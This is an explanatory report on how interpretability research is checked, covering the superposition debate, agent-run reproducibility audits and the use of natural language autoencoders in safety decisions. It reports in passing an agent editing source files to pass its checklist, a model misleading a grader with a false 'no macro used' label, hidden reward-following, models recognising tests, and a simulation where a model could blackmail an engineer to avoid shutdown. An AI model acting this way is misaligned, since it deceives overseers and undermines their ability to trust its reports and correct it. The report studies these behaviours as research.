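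In the LessWrong forum thread *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders then available usually made a language model perform like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Another commenter agreed that using zeros as the baseline gives misleadingly large numbers. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, thought the point seemed right but said that converting loss into computing power is difficult and that he usually reports the change in loss itself. Bushnaq's estimate is two years old and depends on extrapolation, so it may not describe current autoencoders. Reporting the raw change in loss still seems sound, because readers can then apply any baseline.

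### Comparison with simpler tools

An autoencoder with all these faults might still be useful, but it should then be compared with the best simple method for the same job. One such job is steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations. *Methodological disaster zone* (2026) is a page by an adviser to two of the researchers in this dispute, who also wrote a song mocking both sides. The page links a paper subtitled "Even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders" and a reply called *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines*.

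The two titles can both be true. The reply's title holds if some way of choosing or using features beats the baselines, while the original's warns about how autoencoders performed as people had been using them. An official deciding whether to rely on an autoencoder would want to know which version the company used and whether it tuned the simple method as carefully as the complicated one.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested individual neurons, which need no extra training, for steering models and for detecting harmful text. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. As detectors, they generally did better than keyword or similarity search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. If the paper had compared them only with keyword search, readers might have overrated them.

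A tool that performs worse than a trained classifier can still be useful. There are no labelled examples for training a classifier to detect a kind of deception that nobody has thought of, but a method that needs no labels might reveal it. A paper that makes this argument should show that its method has found something previously unknown.

### Do networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons?

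Researchers train sparse autoencoders mainly because of a theory called superposition. A network can represent a concept as a direction in its activations, and a space with 1,000 dimensions has room for far more than 1,000 directions that are nearly at right angles to each other. According to the theory, networks use this room to store more concepts than they have neurons. A single neuron then helps represent many unrelated concepts, and researchers need an autoencoder to separate them.

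In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* disputed this. Cammarata, who works at the AI company Goodfire, had helped to establish the theory. The essay, which he calls a working hypothesis, argues that researchers can study neurons directly because most neurons have one understandable function.

Part of Cammarata's evidence is a correction of his own earlier work. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in an image classifier where a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons to save space. It became the original example of superposition. The theory requires a later neuron to read the car feature back out of that combination, and Cammarata now argues that none does. He writes that the circuit was "the only one I ever saw", and he knows of no second published example. A reviewer in 2020 could have noticed that there was only one example, but few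 would have guessed that one of its discoverers would later reject it.

His figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. About 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project he had started classed only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable. The two projects used different models and tools, so the difference doesn't measure how much more interpretable networks have become.

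The 90% figure also depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Someone who counts those weak responses as separate jobs will get a lower figure. He says that the figure changes with such choices and cautions against relying on it too much. A firmer estimate would need a counting rule fixed in advance and applied by people who don't know which result anyone hopes for.

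*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that a neuron can also have several meanings without any superposition. For example, a network with two neurons might represent "cat" along the direction (1, 1) and "car" along (1, −1). The first neuron then responds to both cats and cars, but there is no superposition because the directions are at right angles and the network stores no more concepts than it has neurons. Finding neurons with mixed meanings is therefore only weak evidence for superposition, and evidence against superposition doesn't show that every neuron has a single meaning.

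Goodfire followed the essay on 10 November with a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). It reports that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialist parts ("experts") of a Qwen model raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote descriptions of neurons, and another model used these to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy when the comparison passages were random text. Random text is an easy comparison because a description such as "Colorado" will separate passages about Colorado from most other text. Comparing them with passages about Utah would be a harder test.

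When the other model used the descriptions to simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token, the simulation repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching that neuron off. This is better evidence because it tests the neuron's effect on the model. The paper also includes baselines with random directions, a kind of control that many earlier papers on features lacked.

Eighteen days later, the pseudonymous account inneratom-ai (2026) posted a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. It applied the same sort of sparsity test to 23 open models, keeping the rise in loss at 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of dense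 models, by factors of 1.4 to 6.1.

The reply also found that Goodfire had left an always-active expert in the Qwen model untouched. With that expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, compared with 7.8% of the neurons Goodfire had counted. This usefully corrects the sparsity figure, but the reply's title, too, claims more than its evidence supports. A larger model may need more neurons for each token because it represents more things, even if every neuron has one job. The post says a separate study of the 90% claim will follow.

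*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), by researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme, reached a result closer to Cammarata's by looking at what neurons add to the model's output instead of what makes them fire. It describes a neuron that is active for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the Gospel writer John. Judged by its inputs, the neuron seems to mix unrelated subjects, but its only effect on the output is to add "John". In the paper's samples, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer.

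There may also be a middle position. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects no superposition in the neurons but something like it in the residual stream, the running list of activations that passes from layer to layer. She argues that the stream needs compression more than the neurons do, and that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If she is right, clean neurons would not make autoencoders pointless, since researchers often train them on the residual stream.

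Other specialists were less enthusiastic. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. Hilton's point holds even if the 90% figure is right, because someone could know what each neuron responds to and still be far from knowing how hundreds of thousands of them together produce a lie.

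Neurons have one advantage over autoencoder features in the tests described above, because they are part of the model and do not vary with the seed used to train an autoencoder. Researchers still need null controls for their descriptions of neurons, and several circuits built from the same neurons can still meet the causal criteria.

None of the main contributions to this dispute needed a conference's approval to reach the public. The first detailed tests came within weeks, compared with 7 to 11 months in the earlier cases. But a policy official following the argument would have had to weigh a company's essay against an anonymous account's first post, without a reviewer to explain which numbers measured the same thing.

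### A checklist for reviewers

A reviewer can apply much of this without running anything. The middle column below lists what they can settle from the paper alone, if the authors have reported it.

| Check | Can verify from the paper | Needs code, data or a new experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Null control | Whether the authors ran the same analysis on a randomised network, and how far apart the scores are | Whether the randomised network was a fair comparison in practice |
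| Seeds and samples | How many runs there were, and whether the feature or circuit in the headline claim recurred | Whether it recurs in runs the authors didn't report |
| Uniqueness | Whether they searched for rival explanations, and whether "the mechanism" should be "a mechanism" | Whether a rival exists |
| Faithfulness score | Which ablation they used, and whether the score holds under a second one | What the score would be under an ablation they left out |
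| Usefulness | Whether they compared the method with a strong simple one, given the same labels | Whether they tuned both equally well |
| Counting rule | What counts as "interpretable" or "one job", and who judged it | Whether independent judges would agree |

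## What happens when the code is re-run

To answer the questions in the last column of that table, a reviewer has to open the code and usually run it. In *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues had people and an AI agent do this for 30 pieces of interpretability research.

### Thirty outputs and a checklist

The 30 outputs came in three groups of ten. For the first group, an AI research agent tried to rediscover a known result, such as the circuit GPT-2 uses to complete "Anna and Tom met, and Anna gave a book to" with "Tom". For the second, an agent explored an open question, such as how a model recognises sarcasm. The third group was code that human researchers had published with their papers, including Meng and colleagues' code for editing facts in a language model.

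Each output had to pass or fail about 20 items under three headings.

| Heading | What an output had to show, for example |
| --- | --- |
| Coherence | The conclusions match the recorded results, the effects are not trivially small, and the key results have error bars or a statistical test |
| Reproducibility | The code runs and computes what the authors describe, and a fresh run gives figures within 5% of the originals |
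| Generalisability | The finding holds for at least one new model and one new input |

Bai and colleagues built their agent, MechEvalAgent, on Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. One copy of the agent repeated the experiments without access to the original report, so that it couldn't copy the conclusions, and another compared the two sets of results. They ran the whole evaluation three times and counted an item as passed only if it passed every time. A human expert also went through each output with the same checklist, which included re-running the code.

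More than 90% of the outputs failed at least one reproducibility item, and 80% failed at least one coherence item. The human experts found 87 failures. The agent found 67 of those and 51 others.

One of the 51 was in an attempt to explain how GPT-2 completes acronyms, such as "CEO" after "Chief Executive Officer". The research agent reported a correlation of 0.66 for its circuit, but the re-run gave 0.72. The original code had used only the first 20 examples, which the report didn't mention. The error happened to make the circuit look worse than it was, but a reader would still have assumed the score covered the whole dataset. The evaluating agent caught this in all three runs, and the human expert missed it.

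Another failure was an overclaim. In the task about who receives something, the research agent tested its circuit by measuring how much of the model's preference for the right name remained when the circuit ran on its own. The result was −4.2%, meaning the circuit slightly preferred the wrong name, but the report said that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. Finding this mistake did not require re-running the code, because the −4.2% was already in the agent's notebook. Bai and colleagues suspect that research agents sometimes repeat published conclusions they remember from training.

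The agent missed 20 failures that people found. In a study of multilingual instructions, for example, a human expert noticed that a score of +0.13 came from a single translation task, although the report presented it as a result for the full task.

### What the agreement figures measure

The agent agreed with the human experts on more than 80% of items. Agreement fell to about 45% when Bai and colleagues gave it only the written report, or let it read the code but not run it. These figures are weaker evidence than they appear to be that reviewers who only read papers miss a great deal.

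Most items passed, so even a useless evaluator could agree with the experts on most of them. The agent's agreement with the experts averaged 82.5% across the three groups. They disagreed about 71 failures, of which 51 were reported only by the agent and 20 only by the experts. If those 71 make up the other 17.5% of verdicts, there were about 400 verdicts in all. An evaluator that passed everything would have disagreed with the experts only on their 87 failures, so it would have agreed with them about 79% of the time. The agent found 67 of those 87 failures, which is better evidence that it works than its agreement rate.

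The restricted versions did badly largely because they marked too many items as failed, particularly items they couldn't test. The checklist is therefore hard to complete without running code, but this doesn't show that someone who only reads will miss overclaims. Even the full system ran no code when it checked whether conclusions matched the recorded results.

Some of the 51 further issues are also minor, such as copied code, which rarely makes a claim false. One item was whether any code repeated other code without adding information, and the agent and the experts agreed on it for only 30% to 40% of outputs, which implies around 20 disagreements. Bai and colleagues explain that the agent objected to copied blocks of code that the experts accepted, so copied code could account for up to two-fifths of the 51 issues.

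The human side of the comparison is also limited. The three experts co-wrote the study, and only one of them judged each output, so we don't know how often two experts would have agreed. They also rated the agent's explanations above 4.7 out of 5. Only ten outputs were human-written, and Bai and colleagues chose those rather than drawing them at random, so we can't use the failure rates to estimate how common such faults are in accepted papers.

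### What a failed run says about a claim

The checklist records a failure for two of the human-written repositories, but their problems were very different. In one, from a study of how language models track characters' beliefs, a notebook wouldn't open because its file lacked closing brackets. Someone could probably fix that in minutes, and it has no bearing on whether the claim is true. The other, from a study of how to erase concepts from a model, had no code for the probing experiments or for the attacks that tested whether the erasure held, although the paper reported results for both. That problem is more serious because a reader can't check an important part of the evidence.

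A successful re-run can also be weak evidence for a paper's claim. Someone could reproduce every successful edit with Meng and colleagues' code and still not know where the model stores its facts. Suppose that 70% of sound papers and 60% of papers that overclaim re-run cleanly. A clean run would then raise a reader's confidence in a claim from 50% to only 54%.

In early runs, the agent sometimes altered the source files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to files and tracked every change, which nearly solved the problem. But the agent still sometimes changed code that it was supposed to copy exactly, and it tended to use any ambiguity in the checklist to award a pass. A conference that used such an agent would need to keep the original files out of its reach and have someone check what it ran.

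### Testing a claim without the paper

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, gave their AI system one claim from each of 16 recent interpretability papers and had it design and run its own test of each claim, without access to the paper or its code. This is replication rather than reproduction, so the system is less likely to repeat a flaw in the original prompts.

Three human experts scored the tests for reliability. Mechanist got 87.2% for its use of data, 83.3% for experimental design, 92.2% for execution and 86.5% for analysis. Claude Code, working without Mechanist's library of interpretability methods, scored lower on all four. In one case, Claude Code replaced the required steering method with a different one, while Mechanist used the right method.

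These percentages describe how well the system ran its tests, not the share of claims that held up, since a careful test that refutes a claim can also score highly. But the experts did consider whether the final interpretation matched the original paper or, if it didn't, whether the system explained the difference plausibly. That criterion may favour tests that confirm the paper.

Mechanist scored lowest on safety, at 67.4%. The 16 papers covered nine topics, so that score is probably based on very few papers, but it suggests caution in applying the system to the interpretability claims that AI safety relies on.

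### The Reproducibility Challenge

People were repeating published work long before agents could help. The researcher Joelle Pineau launched the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge in 2018, and it is an official track at NeurIPS in 2026. According to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*, reports must first pass review at TMLR, and a careful attempt that fails to reproduce a result is as valuable as one that confirms it. The University of Amsterdam built a course around the challenge.

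In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) at Amsterdam repeated a 2024 study by Ortu and colleagues of what happens when a prompt contradicts a fact the model has learned. A typical prompt says that Google developed the iPhone, then repeats the sentence but stops before the company's name. The model can answer "Apple" from memory or copy "Google" from the prompt. Ortu and colleagues had concluded that a few attention heads largely determine which answer the model gives.

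The code was available but scattered over several branches of the repository, and many scripts needed substantial changes. According to the paper, the models completed every sentence in the dataset correctly when nothing contradicted them, but GPT-2 did so for only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts. After Dotsinski and colleagues filtered the prompts again, the main findings still held for both of the original models.

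The replication also tested conditions that the original study had not covered. In GPT-2, strengthening the attention of two heads raised the share of factual answers from 5% to 46%. Turning the repeated sentence into a question raised it to 50% without changing the heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model, the equivalent changes to its heads raised the share only from 15% to 22%.

The result also depended on the subject of the prompt. More than half of the prompts were about vehicles or electronics, where product names often include the company's name, as in "Honda Aviator". For most other subjects, GPT-2 still usually copied the false answer after the change to its heads. If the team had stopped after reproducing the original numbers, they would have confirmed the paper without learning how narrow its finding was.

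The challenge covers only the papers that people choose to repeat. In July 2025, TMLR gave a reproducibility certificate to a second study of the same paper by Ortu and colleagues. The second study shares an author with the first. Two reports on one paper help people understand its finding better, but many other papers are never picked.

### Audits of many papers at once

Agents make it possible to check more papers, including ones whose experiments nobody would have volunteered to repeat. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues used an agent to audit a random sample of 100 experimental papers from the conference. Only 87 had code that the agent could retrieve, and only eight had code that it could find for every result it traced. The agent reported 609 discrepancies between papers and code. Eleven researchers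 checked 120 of these and judged only 1.7% incorrect, so most are probably real. Many were gaps in the code, which leave a claim unchecked rather than refuted.

SAI, a company whose co-founder was senior author on Bai and colleagues' study, tried to re-run all 168 papers that ICML 2026 had selected for talks. 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology press, reports that SAI completed 105 reproductions. SAI could reproduce more than 80% of the claims in only eight papers and more than 40% in 34. *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026) gives the same eight and 34, but out of 92 papers with at least five checkable claims. On either count, SAI reproduced more than 80% of the claims in fewer than 10% of the papers.

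Many of the failures came from missing files and broken software, and four papers relied on models that are no longer available. But 程 also describes a discrepancy that a reviewer could not have seen from the paper alone. The paper's main selling point was that it trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, while the released model had 6.31% trained.

Different people can also get different results from the same paper. In a 19-day event run by the AI company Hugging Face, 1,221 participants used coding agents to test claims from 2,226 ICML papers. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 51% of the papers had at least one verified claim and 23% had at least one that was falsified or contested. For 242 papers, independent teams reached conflicting results. Small budgets may be part of the reason. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) offered the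 first 750 participants only $20 each in computing credit, and a team that shrinks an experiment to fit that budget may fail to reproduce a claim that is true at full scale.

All three audits covered machine learning in general, so their rates may not apply to interpretability. Interpretability studies often use small public models, which should make them easier to repeat than most machine learning studies.

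### What the checks would cost

The human experts in Bai and colleagues' study spent an average of 2.2 hours on each output. They spent longer on the human-written repositories, an average of 3.35 hours, and that figure is the better guide to conference papers. Conferences don't publish a yearly count of accepted interpretability papers, so the last two rows below use round numbers.

| Papers to check | Hours at 3.35 each | Roughly |
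| --- | --- | --- |
| One ICLR reviewer's five papers | 17 | 2 working days |
| 100 accepted interpretability papers | 335 | 2 months for one person |
| 500 accepted interpretability papers | 1,675 | 1 year for one person |

Two more days is a lot to ask of a volunteer, but a paper's four reviewers don't all need to run its code. If ICLR had arranged one check for each of its 19,525 submissions in 2026, the work would have averaged about 3.6 hours per reviewer.

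Checking only accepted interpretability papers would take far less work. If each of ICLR's 76,139 reviews that year took three hours, checking 500 papers a year would add less than 1% to reviewing time. A conference could pay one or two specialists to do the checks, and they would probably get faster with practice.

Agents would reduce the hours further. MechEvalAgent took about an hour for each human-written repository. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes another conference, where agents spent 6.34 hours running commands to audit 74 figures and 59 tables. People still had to compare the resulting plots with those in the papers, and they discussed unresolved problems with the authors.

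Computing costs vary much more. Dotsinski and colleagues used 57 hours on one graphics processor and its attached cores, plus 40.5 hours for tests and failed runs. At an assumed $3 an hour, the total is about $290. For the ICML talks, 机器之心 puts the median cost of a full reproduction at about $8,900, with 17 papers above $100,000. A claim about a large model could therefore cost hundreds of times as much to check as one about GPT-2.

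The test that takes 3.35 hours is also fairly shallow. Under Bai and colleagues' checklist, a finding can pass the item on new inputs if it holds for one new example. For example, the claim about competing answers could have passed with one more prompt about a Honda.

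## How interpretability evidence enters safety decisions and who checks it

Anyone can repeat an experiment on GPT-2, because the model is public. A company deciding whether to release its newest model needs evidence about that model, and hardly anyone outside the company can examine its internals. Companies publish some of this evidence in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and the results of its safety tests. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it argues that the risk from its models is at a certain level. These reports are close to safety cases.

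### What the system cards use

The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists three interpretability tools: sparse autoencoders, attribution graphs and activation oracles. Attribution graphs estimate how much each autoencoder feature contributed to an answer, and activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about activations. Anthropic also examined the internals of Claude Mythos Preview before releasing it, and the summary of its card for the later Claude Mythos 5 includes an interpretability finding.

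| Model | What Anthropic found inside it | What Anthropic did with the finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | An early version that answered an English prompt in Russian had classed the user as a Russian speaker well before it replied | Searched for faulty training data, and found it |
| Claude Mythos Preview | After breaking a rule against using macros, the model treated a false "no macro used" label as a way to mislead the grader | Reported it as hidden reasoning about grading |
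| Claude Mythos 5 | The model is "aware" that some of its reckless actions are transgressive | Reported it as a concern about the model's behaviour |

Anthropic's staff made these findings while testing models before their public release. None came from a conference paper, and a conference takes months to reach a decision. Conference papers matter here mainly because they test the methods. For example, the work on random networks and unstable features gives readers reason to doubt the label on an autoencoder feature from any model.

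The decision to release Opus 4.6 seems to have depended very little on interpretability. According to the card, Anthropic's specialist teams tested the model for dangerous capabilities, an internal "stress testing" team criticised their report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided which safeguards the model needed. The hardest question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic had once planned to rule this out if a model scored low enough, but Opus 4.6 roughly reached the cutoff, so the company relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought it could. The interpretability work was part of a separate alignment assessment, and Anthropic wrote that nothing in that assessment was serious enough to affect the release.

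Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 later raised the company's rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing what its models did in recent incidents during cybersecurity tests.

In the Mythos 5 finding, "aware" could mean that features with labels like "rule-breaking" were merely active while the model acted, or that suppressing those features changed what the model did. If Anthropic overclaimed here, it made its own model look worse, which is less dangerous than overclaiming in a finding that reassures people.

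### Turning activations into sentences

The findings about Russian and macros came from natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which the summary of the Opus 4.6 card doesn't mention. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) described the method in May, three months after the card. The paper appeared on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes its own work.

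An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation h and writes an explanation z, usually a few short paragraphs. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the explanation and tries to rebuild the activation. Training adjusts both to reduce the average squared error:

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

Here R(z) is the rebuilt activation. To make the error easier to interpret, the researchers compare it with the error from always guessing the average activation h̄:

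score = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

A score of 0 is no better than guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. The NLAs in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The formula doesn't reward an explanation for being true, or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

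The explanations contain false details. When Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet about a rabbit, the NLA quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the prompt. On average, deleting true claims from explanations damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the effect was too noisy to identify which individual claims were false. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training.

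A researcher can check the prompt to catch a quotation that the NLA invented, but has nothing to compare an invented suspicion or motive with. Some of the language about suspicions and motives may come from how the verbaliser was trained. The researchers first trained it on summaries in which another Claude model imagined what a language model would be "thinking about" as it read a text. They acknowledge that the instructions for these summaries are deliberately leading and introduce unknown biases.

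The Russian case is more convincing because the confirmation came from outside the NLA. The explanations mentioned Russian long before the model switched to it, and the same was true of the target languages in four other transcripts. This made the researchers suspect that someone had translated training prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. They then found training data of this kind.

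In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose correct answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's output suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance, and an attribution graph supported this. The graph is useful evidence, but it is less independent than the training data because it relies on autoencoder features.

### Did Opus 4.6 suspect that it was being tested?

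A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than in normal use. Researchers can notice when a model writes that it may be in a test, and Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 wrote this significantly more often than earlier models. But a model might recognise a test without mentioning it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to look for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested but didn't say so in writing. They took 50 random tokens from each response, generated an explanation for each token, and had a language model judge whether the explanation showed awareness of being tested. They flagged a response if at least one of its explanations did. More than 5% of responses were flagged on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in writing.

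Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, puts the rate at 16% in a test of destructive coding, 26% on the programming problems in SWE-bench Verified, and below 1% on ordinary conversations.

A response is flagged if any one of its 50 explanations is, so the measure is sensitive to small grading errors. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the language model 97% of the time. If the language model wrongly flagged 3% of explanations, independently, it would flag 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or 78%, of responses from a model that suspected nothing. The low rate on ordinary conversations shows that false alarms are much rarer than that in normal use, but not how common they are on text that looks like an exam.

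The researchers did three tests to see whether the measure follows the model's suspicion:

- They compared evaluations with real use, where suspicion should be lower.
- They added or subtracted a direction associated with being tested. On all six evaluations in the main experiment, the measure rose when they added it and fell when they subtracted it.
- They rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. A chemistry question with four lettered options became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were within the noise.

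We would expect all these results if the NLA detects the model's suspicion, but they would also be likely if it detects only the style or subject of the text. Rewriting an exam question as a chat removes the exam style, and adding a "testing" direction to the activations might make any accurate description of them mention tests.

The paper's grading examples count "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" as awareness of being tested. GPQA is a well-known set of science questions, and a model can recognise its style without believing that anyone is testing it, since students often paste exam questions into chatbots. A sample of real homework requests would be a good control. If the measure flagged them as often as benchmark questions, it would be detecting the style of the question.

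In their abstract, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe cases where Claude "believed, but did not say" that it was being evaluated. Later they say that the model's beliefs are unobservable and that they have shown only a directional relationship. A conference reviewer could have noticed this mismatch from the text alone and asked for a weaker verb than "believed".

The measure can also miss suspicion. In a simulation where Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the NLA explanations showed awareness less often than the model expressed it in writing. The researchers attribute this to the sampling. If signs of awareness appear on 1% of a response's tokens, a random sample of 50 tokens would include at least one of them only 39% of the time (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). But the explanations also showed no awareness on tokens right next to the written suspicion, so sampling more tokens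 might not fix the problem.

### What people without the weights can repeat

Anthropic released its training code, along with finished NLAs for several open models and a website where anyone can try them. Training on Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 graphics processors after the initial preparation. At $3 per processor-hour, that costs about $1,700, which many university groups could afford. A researcher named Chalnev independently developed a similar method, which gives the general idea some outside support.

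| Claim | What an outsider can do |
| --- | --- |
| NLAs can give informative explanations | Test this on open models |
| The activations of Opus 4.6 showed signs of suspicion | Read the published excerpts, but not repeat the measurement |
| Faulty training data caused the switch to Russian | Nothing, because the training data is private |
| Opus 4.6 followed a hidden reward instead of the user's request | Send the same prompt to the public model |

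In the last row's experiment, a user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. In Anthropic's runs, Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number. According to the paper's appendix, the result doesn't seem to replicate through the public service, because it depends on small details of how the model generates text. So outsiders may be unable to reproduce the behaviour, let alone check what caused it.

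A successful replication on Gemma would make the method more credible, but it would not show that Opus 4.6 suspected a test. The result can depend on details that differ between models. When the researchers studied a model with a planted hidden motive, the output of an NLA trained near the middle layer included the motive, while the output of one trained two-thirds of the way through the model included only particular symptoms.

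Anthropic could allow a better check without sharing its weights. An outside team could choose the prompts, including the homework controls, and send them to Anthropic to run through its NLA. The team could then grade the explanations without knowing which prompts came from evaluations. It would still have to trust Anthropic to run the tool as agreed, but would no longer depend on the company's choice of examples.

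### What a safety case needs from this evidence

How much a mistake in a finding matters depends on how the safety argument uses the finding. Suppose a company tests a model for destructive coding 100 times and it behaves well every time. If the trials are independent, the true failure rate is probably below 3% (with 95% confidence, the limit is about 3/n for n trials without a failure). But trials in which the model suspected a test may be weak evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one.

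If an NLA flags 16 of the 100 trials, 84 remain and the limit rises to 3.6%. If the model actually suspected a test in 80 of the 100, only 20 remain and the limit is 15%. An NLA that wrongly flags exam style as suspicion therefore makes this argument more conservative. The misses in the blackmail simulation are more worrying, because they would make a model look safer than the evidence supports.

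A company might also want to argue that its model has no hidden motive because an audit found none. In Anthropic's test on the model with a planted motive, AI auditors with an NLA but no training data identified it in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% without the NLA. That is a real improvement, but it makes a failed search weak evidence. If someone thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden motive, and an audit that would find it 15% of the time finds nothing, the chance falls only to:

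0.10 × 0.85 / (0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90) ≈ 8.6%

This assumes that the audit never raises a false alarm. Twenty independent attempts would find the motive 96% of the time and give much more reassurance. But all the attempts in Anthropic's test were on one model with one motive. If an NLA can't express a different motive in words, running it 20 times won't reveal that motive.

An interpretability tool can help find a problem even if no one knows how often it misses problems. The NLA gave Anthropic a reason to search the training data, and the search would have failed if the lead had been wrong. To use the NLA to rule a problem out, Anthropic would need to know how often the tool misses that kind of problem, ideally on models similar to the one it plans to release.

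The researchers who build these tools mostly recommend them as a supplement. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call NLAs a complement to other techniques and suggest using them to generate hypotheses, which people then test by other means. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on specific safety problems and measuring its progress. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says one practical use of a model's internals is to steer it away from the thought that it is being tested.

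Evidence described as supplementary can still be essential to a safety argument. If behavioural tests show that a model is safe only if it didn't recognise them as tests, and an NLA is the main evidence that it didn't, the whole argument may depend on the NLA. A supplementary method is most valuable when it catches problems that the other tests miss, so its developers should measure how often it does.

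### Who reviews the risk reports

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. In the first, which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by these models was very low but not negligible. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted versions of the report, along with other material, and METR agreed with the assessment in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

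METR then reviewed two versions of the sabotage report for Opus 4.6. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the second version. The reviewers found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places. They expected Anthropic to update the public report to match that version, and they published an appendix on what had changed, which is more than ICLR asks of its reviewers when authors revise a paper.

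METR was more critical of another report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR published an original and an updated review of that section in May. In the updated version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

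The reviewers had no power to block anything. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, and METR's reviews followed in March and May, so the reviews could influence only Anthropic's later decisions. METR does some work before release, including its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. In October, it also reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report.

A METR reviewer can see private material that a conference reviewer never would, and can judge whether the redactions hide anything important. But the company chooses what to share, and METR checks the company's argument instead of building its own. Even with an unredacted report, a reviewer can't use it to rerun an NLA on Opus 4.6. Nor does a second panel review the same material, as one did in the NeurIPS experiments, to show how much the verdict depends on who the reviewers are.

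The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models itself. The Opus 4.6 card has sections on its work and on tests by Apollo Research and Andon Labs. Such tests can reveal behaviour the company missed, but testers who see only a model's outputs can't confirm what the company reports about the model's activations.

Other people have only the published card. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who covers AI, reviews each one at length, often within days. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, he agreed with the decision to release that model but thought Anthropic's process was "breaking down". Nine months later, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed that the newest model's misalignment risk was still low, but complained that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes". Like a conference reviewer, he can point out a missing threshold or a weak inference but has to take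 the measurements on trust.

### Why companies expect to look inside more often

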